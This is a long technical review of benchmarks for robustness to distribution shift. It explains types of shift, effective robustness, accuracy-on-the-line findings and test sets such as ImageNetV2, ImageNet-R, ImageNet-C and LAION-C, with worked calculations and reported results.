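# Benchmarks for robustness to distribution shift: what they cover and what they show about generalisation

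## What distribution shift is and how a benchmark measures it

Developers of machine-learning models usually split a dataset at random, train a model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other, so the two parts differ only by chance. This procedure assumes that training and test data come independently from the same distribution, which the Stanford AI Lab describes as one of the most common assumptions in machine learning. Distribution shift occurs when a model is tested or used on data with a different distribution from its training data. A distribution-shift benchmark is a standard test that pairs training data with test data known to differ in a particular way, so that developers can measure how the change affects a model's performance.

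Hospital pathology provides a clear example of distribution shift. Laboratories diagnose soft-tissue tumours by cutting a thin slice of tissue, staining it with two dyes and, increasingly, scanning the slide into a digital image. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, trained classifiers to distinguish 14 such tumours and look-alike conditions, using slides that one English hospital had stained and scanned. The classifier that used Google's Path Foundation model averaged 91.1% accuracy across the 14 diagnoses on further slides from the same hospital, but 73.6% on 813 slides stained by laboratories at 74 institutions. An older type of network, which had not been trained on large pathology collections as the other models had, fell from 82.1% to 46.6%. Both tests used the same make of scanner but different patients, so harder cases may account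 for part of the loss.

### What can change between training and use

Suppose X is the input, such as the image of a slide, and Y is the correct answer, such as the diagnosis. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each pairing of image and diagnosis. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same joint distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one.

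Calling data OOD leaves open what changed, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for models that learn by trial and error. A more exact vocabulary comes from splitting the joint distribution into factors, which probability theory allows in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of each answer given the input, and P(X|Y) is the probability of each input given the answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which is about models that track what students know, sorts shifts by the factor that changes.

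Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a cyclist is the same in the dark, but few training images look like that.

Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while each answer still goes with the same kinds of input. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses diseases as an example, because a disease causes its symptoms and can become more or less common without those symptoms changing. More patients have flu during flu season, but flu still causes the same fever. A model trained on summer patients will then underestimate the probability of flu, because a fever is more likely to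 mean flu than it was in summer.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and correct answer. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies by region in the United States, so the right word for a picture of one in the Midwest may be wrong in the South. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term to cases where new classes appear, as when a classifier of dogs and cats is given a picture of a fox.

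No method can cope with every conceivable shift. Suppose that the images of cats and dogs stay the same but every label flips, so that all cats now count as dogs. Dive into Deep Learning observes that a learner with only unlabelled test images could not tell this case from one with no shift. Learning under shift is therefore possible only if something stays fixed. Naming a type of shift means assuming what stays fixed, and that assumption can be wrong.

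### Domains, groups and the mix of a test set

Another way to describe a shift is by where the data come from. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets, treats all data as a mixture of domains. A domain is a source with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a camera. If domain d has the distribution P_d and makes up a share q_d of the data, the overall distribution is Σ q_d P_d, and a shift is a change in the shares.

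In domain generalisation, the test domains are absent from the training data, as when a model trained on data from some hospitals has to work at another. In subpopulation shift, the training data include every test domain and only the proportions change. For example, a filter for abusive comments may have been trained on few comments about a minority group and now have to handle many. Real problems can combine the two. Koh and colleagues include a satellite-image task in which the test images come from later years than the training images, so the years are new domains, but the regions are the same, and the model should do well in each of them.

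A small calculation shows how much the mix alone can do. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of cases from group A and 60% of cases from group B. If A makes up a share a of the test set, the classifier's overall accuracy is

0.95a + 0.60(1 − a).

A classifier that is right on 95% of group A and 60% of group B scores 91.5% on a test set with a 90/10 mix of A and B, but 77.5% on a 50/50 mix. The score drops by 14 points though the model hasn't changed. The mix can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. A second classifier that is right on 88% of group A and 84% of group B scores 87.6% on the 90/10 test, which is lower than the first, and 86% on the 50/50 test, which is more than eight points higher. The first classifier ranks higher only when A makes up more than about 77% of the test set, so the designer's choice of mix determines the ranking even if the designer has no view on which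 classifier is better.

When only the mix of groups changes, one can calculate the new score from the old test set without labelling new examples. Each case gets a weight equal to its group's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for a case from A and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for a case from B. The weighted accuracy is again 77.5%. This method, called importance weighting, is valid under covariate shift. In general, the weight of an input x is its probability under the test distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution.

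Importance weighting has two weaknesses that matter for benchmarks. A kind of input that never occurred in training has probability zero there, so its weight has no finite value, and a new hospital may supply many such inputs. The method also gives inaccurate estimates if the analyst has misjudged the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models that predict which customers will leave. Recorded customer activity may change because the company has different customers, or because a faulty join between two databases has corrupted the records of customers who behave as before. Importance weighting estimated the model's performance accurately when the customers had changed, but much less accurately when the join had failed. An analyst cannot tell from the recorded data alone which has happened.

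Changing the mix of groups can also change P(Y|X), so it is not always a covariate shift. This happens when the groups have different correct answers for the same input and the input is not enough to tell which group a case belongs to.

### What standard training learns

The gap between groups A and B is the kind of thing that ordinary training tends to produce. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model f with the lowest average error on the pooled training data,

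(1/n) Σ L(f(x_i), y_i),

where n is the number of training examples and the loss L measures how wrong each prediction is. If the test data come from the same distribution and the sample is large enough, a low average in training carries over to the test. But an average weights each group by its size. With a 90/10 mix, one point of accuracy gained on A makes up for nine points lost on B.

ERM also uses any association that lowers average training loss, including spurious correlations, which help prediction in the training data but fail or reverse elsewhere. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from patients but struggled to get any from healthy men of the same age, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels,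 diet or alcohol consumption, without detecting the disease itself. The textbook calls the difference between these samples and real patients an extreme covariate shift. That is accurate only if a man's blood fully determines the diagnosis. Otherwise the relation between input and answer changes, because blood typical of an older man indicated disease in the training data but is much weaker evidence of it in a clinic.

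Other cases are harder to spot. *Toward universal representations of the living* describes a hospital early-warning system that predicts which patients will deteriorate, partly from how often staff order laboratory tests and check on the patient. This is useful within one hospital because worried doctors order more tests, but it depends on staff habits, which differ between hospitals.

Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) examined 49 papers and found several conflicting uses of the term. Some papers call a feature spurious when it has no inherent relevance to the task, others when the association does not hold in general. A benchmark can test only the second. For example, a model's score at another hospital cannot show whether test-ordering is inherently relevant to a patient's decline.

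### The choices behind a benchmark

Anyone who builds a distribution-shift benchmark has to make seven choices, deliberately or by default:

- the type of data, such as photographs, tissue slides, tables, speech or text;
- the task, for instance naming the object in a photograph or locating it;
- the source of the shift, meaning what differs between training and test data and how the difference came about;
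- the severity of the shift;
- the ID comparison, the score against which to measure any drop;
- the metric, which may be an average over all test cases or the result for the worst group;
- the models to test.

A benchmark's coverage is the range of data types, tasks, sources of shift and severities that it samples. The other three affect how large the drop in performance appears and what it can be compared with.

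Designers differ most in where the shift comes from. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish synthetic shifts from natural ones. In a synthetic shift, someone modifies existing images, for example by adding blur. In a natural shift, the images are unmodified but come from elsewhere, such as new photographs taken in other people's kitchens. With a synthetic shift, the designer knows exactly what changed and can apply the same change to any image. Natural shifts are closer to what a model encounters in use, but several things usually change together, as they did between the slides from one hospital and those from 74 institutions.

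Some designs get part of the benefit of both. Chai and colleagues also took one case of each of the 14 tumour types, cut serial sections from a single block of tissue, and sent one section to each of 30 hospital laboratories to stain in their usual way. Because the tissue was nearly identical and the variation in staining was real, the collection isolates the effect of the laboratory, but it has only one patient per diagnosis. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting trajectories, controls the shift by re-splitting existing data. One function describes each recorded scenario along a chosen dimension, and a splitting rule then withholds scenarios at one end of that dimension from training. Format and data quality stay constant, so only the chosen dimension varies by design.

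Measuring the severity of a shift requires a scale, which natural shifts seldom provide. *INCONVENIENT* (2026), which tests language models on predictions from unrepresentative samples, distorts a relationship in the training data by an adjustable amount. The shift can be made more severe by shrinking the subset of data that the model receives, distorting a more informative feature, or changing the strength of that feature's relationship to the answer by a larger amount. Testing at several settings shows how performance declines as the shift becomes more severe, which a single setting cannot show.

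The choice of metric can hide a failure. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, trained four classifiers to sort breast-tissue slides into benign, atypical and malignant. They report the AUC, which measures how well a model's scores rank slides of one class above the rest. It fell only slightly, from 0.86–0.88 on the original collection to 0.82–0.86 at a new hospital. But a clinic needs a fixed threshold to decide which slides to clear as benign. The threshold chosen on the original data correctly cleared about half of the benign slides in that collection and only 0–7% of those at the new hospital. Benign slides there received scores closer to those of lesions, so the threshold no longer worked even though the ranking stayed mostly intact.

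Averages similarly hide groups on which a classifier does poorly. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any single group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it beside the average. For the classifier in the calculation above, it stays at 60% when only the proportions of the groups change. However, it may be calculated from very few cases, and it covers only the groups that the designer thought to mark.

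### Claims about a model, a training method or a field

The same test results can support both narrow and broad claims. The narrowest claims are about a single model, for example that a particular tumour classifier will lose accuracy on slides from other laboratories. Supporting this claim requires that model's scores and a reason to think that the laboratories in the test resemble those where a hospital will use it.

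A claim about a training method needs a comparison between models that differ in the method and as little else as possible. Chai and colleagues made such a comparison by adding 121 slides from the multi-institution collection to the 835 they had trained on, then testing both versions of each classifier on the same outside slides. Accuracy rose significantly for four of the seven models, but the changes for the other three could have been due to chance. The claim that adding a few outside slides helps is therefore too broad even for this one task, and results on these slides cannot show whether it holds for other organs or for photographs.

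The broadest claims are about a field's progress, for example that image classifiers have become more robust over a decade. Supporting them requires many models from different years and a way to separate robustness from general improvement, because a newer model may do better on the shifted test only because it does better on everything. For this purpose, Taori and colleagues propose effective robustness, the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy would predict. Such claims also depend on the test continuing to measure the same thing. If later models train on data that resemble the test set, their scores will rise even though they handle unfamiliar data no better than before.

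## ImageNet: robustness to artificial and to natural changes in photographs

Much of the evidence on whether image classifiers have become more robust comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories of object. Developers train a model on ImageNet's training images and report the share of 50,000 other photographs that the model puts in the right category. By 2018 that share had reached 83%, up from 57% for AlexNet, an influential 2012 network. But researchers had been comparing models on the same test photographs for almost ten years, so they might have been choosing designs that happened to suit those photographs.

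### Rebuilding the test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. ImageNet's makers had searched Flickr and similar sites for candidate photographs, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same years and gave workers the same kind of task. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it was its "selection frequency". The workers also judged some of the original test photographs, and for each category the researchers drew ten new photographs with similar selection frequencies. They then removed labelling errors by hand.

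Every model did worse on the 10,000 new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain drops this large, because the margin of error for a test of that size is about one point. Overfitting to the old test set doesn't match the results either, because each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. If years of tuning had merely fitted models to the old photographs, newer models would have gained less on the new test than on the old one. Recht and colleagues concede that this comparison would not reveal overfitting that lowered every model's new score by the same amount.

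The remaining explanation was some difference between the photographs. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same Flickr pool, changing only how often workers had picked the photographs. ImageNetV2 has an average selection frequency of 0.73, and models scored an average of 11.8 points lower on it than on the original test set. They scored 3.2 points lower on a set with an average frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the most-picked photographs, with an average frequency of 0.93. The photographs in all three sets are correctly labelled. A detail of data cleaning therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study.

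*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to a flaw in how the new photographs were matched to the originals. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable a photograph is. If eight of ten pick a new Flickr photograph and eight of ten pick an original, the Flickr photograph is more likely to have scored that high by chance, because the Flickr pool contained many unclear photographs, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered the originals for clarity. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

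Most of the 11 to 14 point drop on ImageNetV2 therefore seems to come from harder photographs rather than from fragility to a trivial change. The bias gives no reason to doubt the ranking of the models, since they were all tested on the same photographs. It also doesn't make the new test unfair to machines in particular. People do about equally well on both sets, according to an experiment that Taori and colleagues cite.

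### Separating robustness from accuracy

OOD accuracy alone is a misleading way to compare the robustness of two models, as Taori and colleagues show with two imaginary models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point ahead on the shifted test because it is a better classifier in general, but its accuracy fell by 14 points under the shift, while A's fell by only 5.

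Judging a model's robustness requires knowing the OOD accuracy that an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would reach. Comparing drops in accuracy is not enough, because the usual drop varies with accuracy. On ImageNetV2, more accurate models lose slightly less, and a classifier that guesses at random shows no drop on any test.

Taori and colleagues estimate this from 78 "standard" models, which developers had trained on ImageNet alone without any technique for robustness. They write acc₁ for accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted test, and fit a line that predicts acc₂ from acc₁. A straight line through the raw percentages would eventually give impossible answers. The one that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNetV2,

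acc₂ = 1.11 acc₁ − 20.2%,

predicts an accuracy below zero for any model under about 18%. Taori and colleagues therefore first put both accuracies on the logit scale,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which has no upper or lower limit and stretches the two ends. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is as large a step as going from 50% to 67%. The line on the new axes is

logit(acc₂) = a + b · logit(acc₁),

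and turning it back into an accuracy gives the baseline

β(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b · logit(x)))).

The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats this baseline:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Two models are enough for a rough estimate of β for ImageNetV2. A line through AlexNet and the best model in the study by Recht and colleagues has b ≈ 0.91 and a ≈ −0.48. It predicts about 69% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 80% on ImageNet, and 82% for a model with 90%. If the shifted test in the example were ImageNetV2, model A would have an effective robustness of about +6 points and model B about −6, so model A would rank above model B, the reverse of their order by raw OOD accuracy.

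High effective robustness can still be useless. A technique may lower a model's ID accuracy so much that the model beats a very low baseline, while its OOD accuracy has also fallen. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that uses the technique with the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

A worthwhile technique should make both ρ and τ positive, but neither number depends on the model alone. ρ also depends on which models set the baseline and how closely they follow the line, and it is hard to interpret if the "standard" test was not in-distribution for the model.

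### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 published models in 213 test conditions. The models include 78 standard ones, 86 that use a technique meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data. The synthetic shifts include 38 kinds of image corruption, many from ImageNet-C, a set of degraded copies of the test photographs. They also include adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes computed to cause errors.

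The seven natural shifts include ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of them shared with ImageNet. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes its objects as more varied in rotation, scale and occlusion than ImageNet's. Its makers also wanted to break the usual pairing of objects with backgrounds. They reported a drop of 40 to 45 points. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, criticised this result because the models had to name one object in a cluttered scene, which confuses recognising an object with finding it. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) recounts Borji's finding that classifying each object in isolation removes a large part of the drop. Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remains.

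The standard models followed the baseline closely. The r² of the fit, which is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for two sets of video frames. Most of the models with robustness techniques lay near the same lines. Those that did better on the shifted photographs usually did so because they were more accurate on ordinary ones.

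Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial examples. For ObjectNet, the correlations were −0.01 and −0.26. Robustness to corruptions was a better predictor on the video frames, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.52.

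Robustness to some individual corruptions tracked robustness to natural shifts more closely than the average across corruptions did, but training on those corruptions did not help. Robustness to changed brightness had a correlation of up to 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but a model trained on brightness changes scored 0.28 points below the ImageNetV2 baseline. A model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point when the test images had altered saturation, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. On video, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19.

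Training on more data was the main exception, but it did not always help. Among accurate models, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 2.1 points. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5 points. A model trained on 300 million images from Google's internal JFT collection reached 1.1, but another trained on the same collection scored −0.23. When Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet, ranging from a half to a thirty-second of the data, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. This suggests that adding more photographs of the same kind does not improve robustness. The larger collections also differ from ImageNet in their contents and labels, so these results don't show what kind of extra data would improve it.

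Adversarially trained models show why relative robustness is necessary, because they can beat the baseline and still be less accurate than ordinary models. They are trained on adversarial examples to make their predictions stable under tiny changes. Taori and colleagues tested this stability on video, counting a model as wrong if it misclassified a frame or any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. The adversarially trained models beat the baseline by an average of 6.7 points on one video set and 4.9 on the other. But among versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, adversarial training lowered accuracy on this test by an average of 8.5 points on the first set and 0.7 on the second.

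ImageNet-A broke the usual pattern among the natural test sets because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but among stronger models each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Selecting photographs that one model misclassifies makes a test that is hard for that model and other models of its time, but later models can improve on it quickly.

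Taori and colleagues concluded that the techniques of the time offered little or no improvement on the natural shifts then available. Their conclusion covers only the techniques they tested and seven test sets.

### Accuracy on the line

The close fits raised the possibility that OOD accuracy in general depends on little besides ID accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. For each pair of an ID and an OOD test set, they plotted every model's two accuracies on probit axes, which stretch the ends much as the logit scale does. They used the name "accuracy on the line" for the pattern in which the models lie close to a single straight line on these axes, usually well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. Changing the network's design, the length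 of training or the amount of ID training data moved a model along the line but seldom off it.

The fit was almost perfect on several rebuilt or related test sets for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories (r² between 0.991 and 0.997), and on ImageNetV2 (r² of 0.996). On satellite images from later years than the training images, r² was 0.984, even with accuracy measured on the region where it was lowest. In these cases, a developer can choose the model that will do best under the shift by choosing the one that does best on the ID test.

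Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each photograph a difficulty t and each classifier a skill s, and suppose that the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

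Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The probit scale undoes Φ, so on that scale accuracy is a linear function of skill. This holds for both test sets, so accuracy on one is a linear function of accuracy on the other, with slope √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of difficulty in the ID and OOD sets. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It makes the strong assumption that classifiers differ only in skill. If some classifiers handle odd backgrounds well and others handle blur well, one number for skill is not enough, and the accuracies need not fall on a single line.

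Miller and colleagues also report where the pattern was weak:

- On Camelyon17, a collection of breast-tissue slides tested on a hospital absent from training, models with about 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, up to 95%.
- On CIFAR-10 pictures with added random noise, r² was 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures.
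- On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, r² was 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch, and the two groups followed different lines. Under another way of splitting the data, the trend was less regular still.

Accuracy on the line therefore needs checking for each shift, and the results on the slides show how misleading it could be to assume that it holds. Miller and colleagues limit their conjecture to named pairs of datasets and to models trained by ERM on the ID data. Later work has also identified conditions that make the relation negative, such as the noisy labels and irrelevant features studied in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

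### The case that artificial changes can help

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the pessimism about robustness techniques. Their main evidence was a new test set, ImageNet-R, of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. ImageNet's makers had told workers to leave such images out. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.1% of ordinary photographs in these categories and 36.1% of the renditions.

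Hendrycks and colleagues then trained the same network on artificially distorted images. Their technique, DeepAugment, passes each training image through another neural network whose internal workings have been randomly altered. They combined it with AugMix, which applies random mixtures of simple edits. Accuracy on renditions rose by more than ten points to 46.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 92.0%, so better ID accuracy cannot explain the gain.

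They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and found that every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. But no technique helped on every shift, and on their other tests the techniques did little. A classifier trained on shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico had an error rate of 27.2% in those countries and 56.7% in France. The best augmentation lowered the error rate in France only to 55.4%, and a change of camera or year hardly affected any model. On photographs of clothing with changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, gains on the shifted tests mostly matched gains on the in-distribution test.

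The results of Hendrycks and colleagues conflict less with those of Taori and colleagues than they appear to. Hendrycks and colleagues were responding to an early version of Taori and colleagues' study, which they took to imply that robustness techniques cannot help with natural shifts. ImageNet-R is a clear counterexample to that claim. Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their own collection and confirmed the gain, with an effective robustness of up to 11.2 points. They also found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Both teams' results are consistent with DeepAugment helping on renditions but not on those two datasets.

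The studies disagree about whether synthetic tests can stand in for natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues call ImageNet-C a systematic proxy for robustness in the real world. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.35 between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R. The correlation was 0.76 among models with robustness techniques other than adversarial training, which gives the proxy some support for one group of models and one kind of shift. The evidence from the blurry photographs is narrower than the word "proxy" suggests, since ImageNet-C contains several kinds of artificial blur. Both studies fit the more modest reading that artificial changes help with a natural shift when they disturb the same features. Distorted training images weaken a model's reliance on texture, which differs between a photograph and an embroidery, but they provide no information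 about what French shopfronts look like.

The two studies also differ on the effect of extra training data. Training first on about 14 million labelled images from a larger version of ImageNet raised accuracy on renditions by only about one point. For a larger network, training first on a billion Instagram images raised it by 33 points. Taori and colleagues found that some models trained on extra data showed effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, while others showed none. Both teams warn that Instagram contains drawings and other renditions, so ImageNet-R may not have been a distribution shift for models trained on Instagram images.

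### What changed with later vision models

Most of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested had learned only from ImageNet's labelled photographs. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million images paired with text from the web. It can classify a photograph "zero-shot", meaning without training on ImageNet, by comparing it with the written names of the categories. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) calculated the share of ImageNet accuracy that models keep under natural shifts. A large CLIP model kept 94%, and two similar models, ALIGN and BASIC, kept 98% and 97%. The most accurate model in the comparison, which had learned from labels, kept 81%. On artificial shifts the CLIP model kept only 68%, and no model that the study tested reached 90%.

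This overturns the expectation that accuracy on natural shifts would stay tied to ImageNet accuracy, but the percentages need care. A zero-shot model has no special advantage on ImageNet to lose, since ImageNet is just another test for it. Training such a model further on ImageNet, known as fine-tuning, shows how much this matters. In results for a smaller CLIP model from *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), fine-tuning had opposite effects on different shifts:

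| Test set | CLIP before fine-tuning | CLIP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 48.3% | 45.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 50.1% | 36.6% |

Even on ImageNetV2, fine-tuning removed most of the model's advantage over older models. Effective robustness fell from about 6 points to less than 1 on the rough two-model baseline above. A developer who looked only at accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 would still conclude that fine-tuning had made the model better under shift. Other ways of fine-tuning in the same comparison kept more of the original accuracy. One of them, WiSE-FT, averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning and reached 82.5% on ImageNet and 75.1% on ImageNet-R.

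Scores on the harder natural tests have continued to rise. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a model that learns from images without labels, and tests it by training only a simple final classifier on ImageNet. The model scored 10 points higher than its predecessor on ImageNet-R and 13 points higher on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two models trained on images with text, SigLIP 2 and PE, outperformed the strongest model trained on labels.

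Some of the older findings have held up. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which changes images gradually along chosen dimensions, still found that ID and OOD accuracy were correlated. Larger models did better under shift, but their higher ID accuracy explained the improvement. Within one family of models, size correlated negatively with OOD accuracy (−0.36) after controlling for ID accuracy. Simple edits also remain a problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of edit, including compression and changes in brightness and contrast. The models were generally not robust, and the edits also lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them.

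Researchers still use the same natural test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, treats ImageNet as in-distribution and ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as natural shifts. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that such sets were designed to differ from ImageNet, so they may not be shifts for a model trained on web data.

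## ImageNet-C and LAION-C: whether a test still lies outside the training data

A test set is out-of-distribution only in relation to some training data, so it can stop being so when the training data changes. This may have happened to ImageNet-C, for years the usual test of how well image classifiers cope with damaged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by running ImageNet's test photographs through 15 programs that each imitate one kind of damage.

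The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged copies of the test set. Where possible, the programs also vary the damage within a level, so that each photograph gets a different pattern of fog, for example. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the collection lacks occlusion, translation and rotation.

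Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet. If E_s,c(f) is the share of images that model f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_s,c(f) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet).

The main score is the mean over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted photographs, but only 55% as many on clean ones. A second version of the score first subtracts each model's clean error, to isolate the errors the corruption adds. By that measure, classifiers had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and may have become slightly worse.

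Most of these corruptions were new to a model trained only on ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the test corruptions, and cited earlier experiments in which networks trained on one kind of blur did not learn to handle others. A model trained on the 15 corruptions could therefore score well without being robust to anything else. But the rules allowed any other training set, which became important once developers trained models on images from across the web.

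### What web training changed

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, which researchers used to train an open version of CLIP. *LAION-C* reports that searching the collection for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up noisy, blurred, snowy and compressed pictures like those in the test. The paper concludes that adding noise or blur no longer counts as a distribution shift for models trained on such data.

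That claim is too strong, because a test set in which every image is badly blurred still has a different distribution from a web collection in which some are. Damaged images used to be a new domain, but web-trained models now face a subpopulation shift instead.

Models can still do badly on corrupted images. Figures in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) imply that a zero-shot CLIP model classified only about 24.5% of its ImageNet-C images correctly. Such studies often use only the highest severity level, so this figure is not comparable with averages over all five levels, but it is evidence against the idea that training on web data makes corruptions easy to handle. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that models that answer questions about images are still sensitive to common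 corruptions, although mild ones sometimes raise accuracy.

The more serious problem is interpreting a high score. A model trained on ImageNet alone could do well on ImageNet-C only by generalising, but a web-trained model may have learned from similarly corrupted images, so we can't tell from its score whether it generalised.

### Six distortions designed to be unfamiliar

LAION-C is an attempt to restore the original test with distortions that should be rare even on the web:

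- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a small unrelated picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and moves the colour channels out of line.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric Shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures over it.
- Stickers pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
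- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid.

The benchmark applies each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet test photographs, which gives 131,040 images. The photographs fall into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Having so few classes lets people take the same test, and random guessing would score 6.25%.

*LAION-C* evaluated 58 vision models, many of them trained on web data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 averaged 19.9% accuracy over all distortions and intensities. The best model, a very large network named EVA, reached 67.5%. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2% on a subset.

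Low scores would mean little if the distortions had destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To check whether they had, the researchers fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers. Most of the images can therefore still be recognised. The experiment also shows that the benchmark would quickly lose its purpose if its distortions entered training sets, and the researchers ask developers not to train on it.

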